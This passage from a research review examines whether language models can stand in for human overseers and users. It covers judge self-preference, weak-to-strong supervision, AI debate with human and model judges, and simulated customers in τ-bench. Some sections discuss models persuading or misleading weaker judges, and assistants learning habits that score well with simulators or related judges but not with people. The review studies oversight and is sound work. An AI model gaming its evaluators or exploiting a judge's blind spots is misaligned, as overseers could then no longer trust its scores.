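The actual results followed this pattern. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially relatives, and underrated more accurate ones. The correct answers were known, so better answers from the relatives don't explain the overrating. The underrating is a serious problem for anyone using an older judge to compare new models, because the judge can't give credit for knowledge it lacks.

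A judge that reads an answer and decides whether it is correct might behave differently from one that uses its own answers as a key. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested nine judges of the first kind on 39 models. They first measured how similar each judge was to each model on multiple-choice questions. The models then answered the same questions in free text, and the judges marked the answers without a key.

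Their similarity measure, called CAPA, corrects for accuracy because two good models agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. Let c_obs be the observed agreement, which is the chance that the two models choose the same option given the probabilities each assigns. Let p₁ and p₂ be the average probability that each model gives to the correct answer. On questions with m options, unrelated models would agree at the rate

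c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(m − 1),

and the similarity is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

The first term of c_exp covers agreement on the right answer, and the second covers agreement on a wrong one by luck. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 is the maximum. For example, on questions with ten options, two models that are 90% accurate should agree 81% of the time by chance, so if they agree 85% of the time, κ is 0.21. Two models that are 50% accurate should agree only 28% of the time by chance, so their κ is also 0.21 if they agree 43% of the time.

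Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation reflects quality, since weaker models also tend to be less similar to a strong judge. After Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant for all nine. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of its smaller relative's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. But Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

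This adjustment is weaker than a direct comparison with correct answers. It assumes that scores rise linearly with accuracy, and it uses multiple-choice accuracy to adjust the scores given to free-text answers. Any real difference in quality that it misses could look like favouritism. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown causation, which would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

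They also compared 130 models with models of about the same accuracy from other developers, and found that the more accurate models made mistakes that were more alike. These models are now old, but if the trend has continued, finding an unrelated judge has become harder.

### Is a judge from another family enough?

The usual remedy for self-preference is to use a judge from a different developer. Wu and Khatua, in *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, give a reason to doubt that this is enough. They work on HumanLM, a Stanford project that trains language models to imitate real users, and they compared people's replies to Reddit posts with replies by GPT-4o-mini. They used Qwen3-8B, a model from another company, to measure how predictable each reply was. For a reply made up of n tokens (words or parts of words), the measure is

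(1/n) Σ log P(token k | everything before it),

which is higher when the model finds the text less surprising.

GPT-4o-mini's replies were in the same highly predictable range as Qwen3-8B's own. Human replies varied much more in predictability and were mostly less predictable. People mocked the poster, described their feelings or explained how Reddit's voting system distorts what users see, while the synthetic replies kept agreeing or disagreeing for much the same reasons.

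Wu and Khatua also used the same algorithm to train one model to imitate 10,000 synthetic replies and another to imitate about 10,000 real ones. The reward was based on how similar the model's reply was to the original. It rose steadily on the synthetic data but barely moved on the real data. A researcher who had only the synthetic replies would have concluded that the algorithm worked.

They suggest that this happens because different language models are converging on similar representations of the world. But the cause may be simpler. Real replies to the same post vary more than simulated ones, so any learner would find them harder to match. Qwen3-8B may also have been trained on text written by GPT models, in which case it would not be independent of them. This is hard to check because companies seldom disclose their training data.

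Predictability may explain most of a judge's bias towards its own text in some tasks and much less of it in others. If it were the only cause, the bias should disappear when all the text is equally predictable. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) checked this with nine judges that graded answers against lists of criteria. Among the most predictable answers, the self-preference ratio, where 1 means no bias, was still 1.48 for programming tasks but only 1.03 for health questions.

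If judges do favour predictable text, however, replacing a GPT judge with a Qwen judge would remove only the preferences specific to GPT. Both judges could still favour text that sounds like a language model over text that sounds like a person. Neither the leakage score nor Roytburg and colleagues' subtraction would detect this, because both methods compare models only with other models.

In Panickssery and colleagues' comparisons, the judges favoured their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a human, but nobody checked which summaries were better. A clearer test would use human work known to be better than the judge's own. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes suitable tasks. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees. If a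 model preferred its own output to an employee's better work on one of these tasks, quality couldn't explain the choice. But the model might favour any model's work, not just its own, in which case switching to another company's judge wouldn't fix the problem.

Belonging to the same model family may by itself matter less in some tasks. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026), judges scored stories by models trained to have different characters, and only slightly favoured stories by models from their own family. But we would also see a small effect if judges from every family shared most of their preferences.

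## Weak models standing in for human overseers

In most of the experiments so far, the simulated overseer was at least as capable as the learner. Research on *scalable oversight* studies how people can supervise AI systems that outperform them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. If evaluators can't tell whether the code is safe to run, their approval is poor evidence that it is.

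Some oversight experiments use human overseers. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did much better on hard questions than the assistant alone or people without it. But many experiments replace the person with a weaker model, in the hope that the gap between a weak and a strong model resembles the gap between a person and a superhuman system. Researchers can then choose the size of the gap, but the two models usually have much more in common than a person and a model do.

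### Learning from a weak supervisor

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a strong model can learn from a weak one without inheriting its weaknesses:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers. This model is the weak supervisor, and its answers to new questions become the *weak labels*.
2. They fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on the weak labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it could do. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

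Their main measure is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

The students nearly always beat their supervisors. Burns and colleagues think this is possible because a large pretrained model already knows a lot about the task, so the labels only need to bring it out. On 22 standard language tasks, the PGR was often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it ranged from about 0 with the smallest supervisors to above 0.4 when the two models were close in size. On the task most like human feedback, training a reward model for ChatGPT, the PGR was usually only about 0.1.

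On the language tasks, the student did much better when Burns and colleagues rewarded it for being confident in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

These scores measure agreement with correct answers, not a judge's opinion, so shared preferences can't directly inflate them. But how the two models are related may affect which of the supervisor's mistakes the student copies.

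### Would a person's mistakes have the same effect?

Burns and colleagues name two important differences between their experiment and the real problem. The first, which they call *imitation saliency*, is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, including their mistakes, while little in the training of today's strong models rewards predicting a small model's mistakes.

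Suppose the ceiling is 100%, the supervisor is right 70% of the time, and the student is right whenever the supervisor is. If the student copies a share a of the supervisor's mistakes, its accuracy is 70 + 30(1 − a) percent, and the PGR is 1 − a. A student that copies 40% of a weak model's mistakes has a PGR of 0.6. If it copied 80% of the mistakes of an equally accurate person, its PGR would be 0.2.

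Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though all were trained to reproduce the supervisors' labels. In initial tests with different kinds of error, students did better when the errors were harder to imitate. These tests don't show how easily a student would imitate a person's errors.

The second difference is *pretraining leakage*. The strong model was pretrained on a great deal of human writing, which probably includes answers to questions like those in the tests. The weak labels may only need to bring out what it learned from that writing. People will not have written down the answers that a superhuman system works out for itself. As a first check, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise models pretrained on unlabeled images. These models still did significantly better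 than AlexNet. Leakage is therefore not necessary for the effect, but it could still explain part of the results on language tasks.

Both differences could make the published results too optimistic. Later work supports the concern about imitation. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error and concludes that too much training on weak labels leads the student to overfit them. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites earlier evidence that wrong labels given with high confidence can ruin learning when the test data differ from the training data, and proposes a way to choose which labels to trust.

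The supervisor in these papers, as in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), is still a model. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) says that its method may not handle the subjectivity and variability of human labels, and leaves this to further research. Burns and colleagues suggest checking more directly, by having third-grade children supervise a strong model and seeing whether the results look similar. The most informative version would compare the children with a weak model that was equally accurate on the same questions, so that only the kind of mistake differed.

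### How debate works

Another approach is to help the overseer judge better. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge picks the winner. Each debater can point out the other's false claims, so the method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

Many experiments use questions about long science-fiction stories that the debaters can read but the judge can't. The debaters can quote short passages, and a program checks that the quotations are genuine. Researchers compare debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears a single adviser argue for an assigned answer. That answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believed the adviser would score 50%.

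Early tests with human judges were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave people one written argument for each answer, which didn't help. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, but people still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

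Longer debates between skilled people worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited mostly experienced debaters and let the judge ask questions and decide when to stop. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the two methods did equally well. So whether debate helps a human judge seems to depend on its format and how well the debaters argue.

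### Model and human judges in the same study

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested both humans and weaker models as judges. The debaters and advisers were GPT-4-Turbo, and each argument they gave was selected as the most persuasive of 16 candidates.

| What the judge received | Language-model judge | People |
|---|---|---|
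| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Both people and the model judged most accurately with debate, less accurately with consultancy, and least accurately with no help. People were more accurate than the model with every method, but debate raised accuracy over no help by 28 points for both. Debate's lead over consultancy was smaller for people (10 points) than for the model (22 points), partly because people had less room to improve. Switching from consultancy to debate removed nearly half of the mistakes for both.

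The human results come from careful, practised judges. Khan and colleagues selected 21 of 30 recruits for their agreement with each other and the quality of their explanations, and ran the main test after weeks of earlier rounds. The 60% figure for people without help comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so the 28-point human gain is less certain than the 10-point lead over consultancy.

A fourth method let the judge comment between rounds. Human judges did exactly as well as before, but all the model judges did worse. A researcher with only model judges would have concluded that the judge's comments are harmful.

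Human and model judges also seem to find different arguments persuasive. Khan and colleagues rated debaters by how often they won before model judges. A version of Claude 2.1 was rated 139 points above a version of GPT-3.5, so it would be expected to win about 69% of debates between them. With human judges, debates by the two models led to very similar results.

This matters for one of the study's main claims, that debate becomes more truthful as debaters become more persuasive. With model judges, more persuasive debaters gained more from arguing for the correct answer. There is less evidence of this trend with human judges. They did judge less accurately when the weaker models debated, but *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that arguing for the truth gave language models a smaller advantage than it gave people, and suggests that this advantage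 may shrink as AI systems become more persuasive. Its participants talked to one side at a time, though, and an opponent might restore some of the advantage.

### A larger study without people

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, using about five million model calls. The main debater was Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones.

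Debate beat consultancy on every task, but it did not always beat giving the judge no help. When only the debaters could read the source text, debate helped every judge except the weakest. When everyone had the same information, it helped GPT-3.5 slightly, made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made both the weakest judge and Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge can be too weak to follow a debate, and that when the judge is identical to the debaters, there is no difference in ability for debate to make up for.

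Whether debate or consultancy ranks higher also depends on how often the adviser is wrong. When Kenton and colleagues looked only at cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, that answer was right 88% of the time on tasks with a hidden text. Trusting the adviser works well in such cases, and consultancy led to higher accuracy than debate on those tasks. But judges believed the adviser about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right, and they were much better at catching its mistakes in debate.

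Kenton and colleagues list the lack of human judges as a limitation. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), which also used only a model judge, notes the same limitation and adds that it is probably worst for subjective questions, where a judge's existing beliefs matter more.

### Recent experiments with both kinds of judge

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people, half with mainstream views and half sceptical, to judge claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it slightly lower, at 60.0%. Debate also beat consultancy with every model judge, so the two methods ranked the same with model judges as with human ones.

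The individual judgments matched less well. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after debates, almost exactly as often as people, but not always about the same claims. The two agreed on 68% of judgments, compared with about 58% if their mistakes had been unrelated. Some of that extra agreement probably reflects claims that were hard for everyone. When GPT-4o played the participants using descriptions of them, its accuracy rose to 78.5%, higher than that of the people it was simulating.

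In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues found a clearer mismatch between human and model judges. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and the questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy changed it from 51.3% to 48.8%. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, accuracy fell under both methods, from 85.3% to 78.9% with debate and from 84.4% to 76.6% with consultancy. Results for other model judges varied widely. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

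The human result is weaker than it looks. The people assigned to debate started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of their gain may be a return to chance. They finished 9 points more accurate than the consultancy group, but the groups seem, from the percentages, to have had only about 90 and 80 people, too few to establish a difference of that size.

Carro and colleagues also tested panels of judges. When people's votes counted in proportion to their confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. The debate did not significantly improve the accuracy of panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and panels of seven were not reliably more accurate than panels of three. We would expect this if copies of one model share most of their mistakes.

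The table shows how far debate led consultancy in each study that used human judges and tested both methods.

| Study | Lead with people | Lead with a model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 10 points | – |
| Khan and colleagues | 10 points | 22 points |
| Rahman and colleagues | 10 points | 19 points (Qwen2.5-7B) |
| Carro and colleagues | 9 points | 2 points (Claude Sonnet 4) |

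The human figures are similar partly by luck, since the tasks and debaters differed, and Michael and colleagues found that debate had no lead over consultancy when GPT-4 was the debater. But debate's lead varies far more with model judges, and is sometimes larger and sometimes smaller than with human judges. Experiments with model judges have usually shown correctly that debate beats consultancy, but they are a poor guide to how much better it is.

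### Which way does shared training push the result?

Shared pretraining can make debate look worse than it is. If the judge has already read the disputed facts, it scores well before the debate and has little to learn from the debaters. Carro and colleagues think this explains much of their result, since Claude Sonnet 4 was right about 85% of the time before it read anything. They also cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which found that debate helps only when the debaters can classify answers better than the judge can. A person who doesn't know the facts could therefore benefit from debates that don't help a model.

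Leakage was a plausible worry for the story questions too. Michael and colleagues note that the stories are old enough to be free online and probably appear in GPT-4's training data. But Khan and colleagues' model judge scored only 48% without help, no better than guessing, so it apparently couldn't recall the stories well enough to use them.

Shared preferences can have the opposite effect. GPT-4-Turbo selected the debaters' most persuasive arguments in Khan and colleagues' study, and in the main tests of debater skill it was also the judge. When a different model, GPT-4-Base, selected the arguments, the judge's accuracy improved less as the selection became more intensive. Some of the benefit of optimising the debaters therefore seems to come from matching the selector to the judge. Human judges had no such match, and still reached 88%. (Kenton and colleagues also suspect that their Gemini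 judges favoured Gemini debaters, because the judges gave GPT-3.5 lower ratings than its abilities would suggest.)

The higher human scores show that debate can work without a judge related to the debaters, and that the model judge's scores didn't overstate how accurate people would be. But the model judge's results could still be inflated, because a model can be less skilled than a person and still benefit from its relation to the debaters. Suppose an unrelated model of equal skill would have scored 70% with debate, and the relation added 6 points. The model judge would score 76%, as it did, and people could still score 88%. Debate's 22-point lead over consultancy with the model judge would then be partly circular, even though people did better with both methods.

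Testing this would require equally skilled judges that differ only in how closely they are related to the debaters. Khan and colleagues also used judges from other model families, and debate beat consultancy with each of them, so that ranking doesn't depend on using a related judge. GPT-4-Turbo judged debates most accurately, but it was both the most capable judge and the same model as the debaters in the main comparison, so either fact could explain its higher accuracy.

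## Language models standing in for customers and other users

A simulated customer takes part in the conversation, unlike a debate judge, who only reads and decides. Like the simulated twins in *PRISM-X*, it can therefore change what an AI agent does as well as the agent's score. In customer service, a program can check the outcome, so researchers can replace the simulator with a person and see whether the agent still succeeds.

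### How τ-bench works

The best-known test of this kind is τ-bench, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. Each task goes like this:

1. A language model plays the customer and receives a goal, such as exchanging a keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches.
2. The agent, another language model, talks to the customer. It has to follow the company's policies and uses software tools to look up and change records.
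3. A program checks whether the final database matches the one correct result, and whether the agent told the customer everything the task required.

The simulated customer doesn't score the agent, so a preference for the agent's style can't inflate the result. But it can make the task easier or harder.

### The same tasks with people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people in the United States played the customers. Three people attempted each of the 165 tasks with an agent based on GPT-5.2. The same agent then served 31 simulated customers.

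The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models playing the user, up to 77.8% of the time. Four smaller models were fine-tuned to act like users or to sound human, and the agent succeeded less often with them than with people. Zhou and colleagues think this is because these models were bad at following the role-play instructions.

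The human figure may be slightly too high, because GPT-5 screened the human conversations for careless role-playing and the researchers kept only those that passed. If careless participants also failed more tasks, the real gap between people and most simulators is larger than the study measured.

The simulated customers wrote very differently from people. GPT-4o is a typical example.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
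|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite expressions | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and later wasn't sure which order it was. In the same role, GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences and volunteered that it didn't remember the order number. The person needed eight turns and GPT-4o needed three.

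Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators give agents an "easy mode" by cooperating too much and offering information too early. This is plausible, but they didn't vary these behaviours one at a time to see which raise the agent's success. One of the fine-tuned models, UserLM-8B, put almost twice as many names, numbers and codes into each message as people did, yet the agent did worse with it than with people.

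### The User-Sim Index

To compare simulators, Zhou and colleagues combined their measurements into a *User-Sim Index* from 0 to 100. If a behaviour has rate M in the simulator and H in people, its similarity score is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o's 49.0% and people's 15.3% for politeness give a score of 48. The index averages six numbers. Four summarise the customer's communication style, way of sharing information, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors. The fifth measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's. The sixth is based on *calibration error*, the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers across levels of task difficulty.

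The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. But a higher score doesn't guarantee more realistic success rates. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 and had a calibration error of 17.2 points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 61.9 but had an error of 8.6 points, close to the 8.1 points between groups of people. A researcher who only wants to know how often an agent will succeed would do better with Gemini than with GPT-5.1, even though Gemini behaves less like a person.

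Asking for more human behaviour didn't fix the problem. In a small test on 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini received a new prompt with instructions to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty roughly twice as often as people do. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

### When people disagree with the rule

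Simulators can also rate the agent after a conversation. Given the human conversations, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than the participants had, by 55% of the scale, and its overall rating was higher by 18%. But it rated task completion slightly lower than people did.

Self-preference could explain the generous ratings, since GPT-5.1 and the GPT-5.2 agent are closely related. But the other models' results make this less likely. On average, the GPT models' ratings were closer to people's than the Gemini models' ratings were, and only slightly further away than the Claude models'. A simpler explanation is that the participants dealt with the agent themselves, while the models only read about it.

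The participants also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic rule. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the rule to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Passing the rule therefore had little connection with whether participants thought the conversation had succeeded.

The rule may have been right in some of those cases. A customer may leave happy without noticing that the agent refunded the wrong card. But the rule accepts only one final database state, and later audits found faults in some of τ-bench's tasks and scoring. The 70.6% probably includes both mistakes by the agent that the customer missed and acceptable solutions that the rule rejected. Someone would have to inspect the conversations to count each kind.

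### Are hard tasks really easier with people?

On the hardest tasks, *Lost in Simulation* found 0% success with simulated customers and 30.8% with people. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers chose the tasks.

The researchers first ran each shop task five times, with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, and gave these 18 tasks to people in four countries. A task counted as one of the hardest if all five runs failed. But a task that the agent completes 20% of the time will fail all five runs about a third of the time, so some tasks were probably in this group by chance.

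A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that all true success rates between 0 and 100% are equally common. A task with k successes in five runs then has an expected success rate of

(k + 1)/7.

If the researchers had repeated their simulation, they should have expected about 14% success on the "0%" tasks and 86% on the "100%" tasks. GPT-4o's overall success rate on the shop tasks is about 68%, which suggests that easy tasks are more common than hard ones. If so, the expected rate for the hardest group could be higher than 14%. So luck could account for roughly half of the 30.8-point gap, and possibly most of it.

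It can't explain the gap on moderate tasks, where three of the five simulated runs succeeded. The model predicts a 57% success rate if the simulation is repeated, but people reached only 39.0%. This gap is better evidence that simulation overstates success, though it comes from just three tasks.

The calibration error has the same problem. It was 15.1 points for participants in the United States, but under the same assumption even a perfect simulator would have an error of about 9 points. The differences between groups are more informative, because everyone drew from the same tasks and the simulated results stayed the same.

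| Participants | Agent's success | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The dialect difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people over 55, at almost 19 points. The Standard American English speakers were all white and the African American Vernacular English speakers were all Black, so the study can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups. Whatever its cause, the disparity would be hidden if researchers used a single simulated customer.

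The researchers also told the simulated customer to be less polite, and 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty group. They interpret this as sensitivity to the prompt, but under the simple model above, about 11 tasks would move if someone repeated the five runs without changing anything. Sorting the tasks with one set of runs and comparing people with a new set of runs would avoid the problem. Zhou and colleagues reduced it by defining difficulty from the average over all their simulators.

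Human role-players are probably a better guide to real customers than language models are, but they can make a task harder than it would be in real life. *Lost in Simulation* examined 45 failed conversations with human role-players and 45 with simulators. The customer alone was responsible for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. Some participants may have misread the written task or forgotten part of it, which is less likely when customers are pursuing their own goals.

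### Does the agent benefit from a related customer?

Keeping the agent the same and changing the customer is one way to check whether these gaps involve circularity. *Lost in Simulation* reports such a test on all 115 shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent.

| Simulated customer | Agent's success |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

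The choice of model to play the customer changed the agent's score by almost 9 points, but the model most closely related to the agent did not produce the highest score. This is evidence against a large advantage from sharing a model family. A small advantage is still possible, because Sonnet 4.5 is newer and more capable than GPT-4o, and its training data might have included τ-bench.

A newer comparison supports this. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 as the agent and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash as customers, and success rates were between 82.4% and 84.4% with all three. The paper compares this with 63.6% with human customers, but that figure appears to come from the earlier study, in which the agent was GPT-5.2. The better agent could therefore explain some of the 20-point gap.

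A better test would use two agents and two customers, one of each from family A and one of each from family B. If S(i, j) is the success rate of agent i with customer j, the average advantage of being related is

½ [S(A, A) + S(B, B) − S(A, B) − S(B, A)].

A generally better agent or an easier customer would raise one added term and one subtracted term equally, so its effect would cancel out. Zhou and colleagues came close to this design when they repeated part of their study with a Gemini agent and five GPT and Gemini customers. But they report only how far the success rates were from people's, not the direction of the difference, so the results can't show whether there is a family advantage.

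This test, like the leakage score for related judges, would not detect habits that all assistant models share, such as polite, explicit phrasing that every company's agents handle well.

### Pushing back like a fact-checker

Real users often object when an assistant disagrees with them. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) tested whether simulated users do the same. Huang took conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and selected those in which the assistant had either challenged or endorsed one of the user's beliefs. Huang then compared the user's next message with one that a simulator wrote from the same point. The main simulator was a GPT model called Luna.

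| Replies that pushed back | After a challenge | After an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |

People pushed back 12.3 points more often when the assistant had challenged them, but Luna's rate didn't change. Huang calls the difference between these two effects the *stance gap*. It is useful because a simulator that was more argumentative than people by the same amount in both situations would have a stance gap of zero.

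Whether Luna pushed back depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. When another GPT model judged the assistant's position correct, Luna pushed back after 21% of challenges and 16% of endorsements. When the position was judged incorrect, those rates rose to 49% and 58%. Real users' rates rose by only about 5 points for both challenges and endorsements. In one conversation, the assistant endorsed a user's argument that nothing ever falls into a black hole. The real user repeated the argument, but Luna, which was supposed to be playing that user, explained why it was wrong.

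The size of the gap is uncertain. When challenged, Luna often replied that the assistant had misunderstood its request, which the study didn't count as pushback. Counting 30–50% of these replies as pushback would shrink the stance gap to 5–8 points. Another GPT simulator and two Claude simulators changed their behaviour more as people did, so the problem doesn't affect all simulators equally.

A simulated user that objects only to errors it recognises can make a test circular. If the simulated user shares a false belief with the assistant, it has no reason to object when the assistant states that belief, while a person who knew better might. Such a user is also a poor test of whether an assistant gives in to social pressure, because it objects mostly when the assistant is wrong.

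### Training on simulated users, testing on people

An assistant trained with a simulated user can learn habits that work only on that simulator. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the improvement carries over to people. They trained copies of a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a larger Qwen model asked to role-play, and another was the same larger model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat. Two language-model judges provided the reward by scoring the conversations from 0 to 10.

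They then followed the design of an earlier project, CollabLLM, and had 283 people work on writing tasks, such as a blog post or a personal statement. Each person saw replies from two assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better reply each time. The table compares these results with those from tests on simulators, where the judges' scores are rescaled to 0–100.

| Test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-player | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
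|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Score with a simulator new to all three | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
| Win rate against the untrained assistant, people | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

Training with the role-player raised the assistant's score by 20 points with that role-player and by 12 with an unfamiliar simulator, but people liked it no better than the untrained version. Changing the simulator therefore revealed only some of the inflation. Part of the rest may come from the judges, because the same two apparently provided both the training reward and these scores. If the assistant had learned to give responses that these judges score highly, it would have kept that advantage with any simulated user.

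The unfamiliar simulator ranked the two trained assistants in the same order as people did. People preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the one trained with the role-player 57.3% of the time. As in *AlpacaFarm*, the simulated results matched human judgments better on the order of the methods than on the size of the gains.

Suh and colleagues also tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from WildChat users, with judges they hadn't used in training. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the untrained one 68.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% in the human study. The tasks differed, which could explain the gap, but WildBench may also favour this assistant because its simulator learned from the same population of users. Larger fine-tuned simulators produced better assistants on WildBench, while larger role-players did not.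 A study with people could check whether the benefit of size holds outside WildChat.

### Why learning to ask questions transferred

Role-playing simulators sometimes work as training partners. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) used one to teach an assistant to ask better questions before generating an image. They removed some of the details from detailed descriptions of photographs and gave the assistant the rest. A Gemini model played the user. It had the full description and answered only what the assistant asked. The reward was the share of removed details that appeared in the assistant's final description.

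After training, the assistant recovered 78.2% of the hidden details, up from 27.7%, when it could ask a patient simulated user a fixed number of questions. Training made almost no difference when it couldn't ask questions, so the assistant had learned to ask better questions rather than to guess better.

In a test with 76 people, each participant saw a photograph, described it to the assistant and answered as many questions as they liked. The assistant's final description was more similar to the reference description than the participant's first attempt, by an average of 0.035 with the trained assistant and 0.018 with the untrained one. The generated images improved by 0.016 with the trained assistant and 0.009 with the untrained one. People also finished faster with the trained assistant, averaging 440 seconds instead of 534.

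The simulation didn't predict how many questions people would answer. In simulation, when the assistants could decide how much to ask, training increased the number of questions. People answered fewer questions from the trained assistant than from the untrained one, an average of 2.8 compared with 4.9, although they gave the trained assistant longer answers. M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have said enough, whereas the impatient simulated user stopped at random. Training with that simulated user gave no clear benefit even when the test users were also impatient.

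The training probably transferred because the simulator's task was narrow. It only had to answer questions about a known description, and the reward depended on specific facts, such as whether a car was red, so the assistant would have gained little by being polite or predictable. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, the role-player had to invent a user's whole side of a conversation and the judges scored general quality, which left more room for the assistant to learn habits that people don't value.

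However, the human test isn't completely independent of the simulation, because a Gemini model measured the similarity and another Gemini model had served as both simulated user and judge in training. People supplied the conversations, but they didn't rate whether the final images matched what they wanted. Such ratings would show whether these fairly small gains in similarity are noticeable.

### Training and testing only on simulators

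Phan and colleagues tried to make the training partner more realistic. Their simulator, MIMESIS, learned from human conversations and from users' reports of what they were thinking. The researchers also rewarded it for showing 13 difficult behaviours they had found in real conversations, such as adding requirements late, contradicting itself or refusing to clarify a request.

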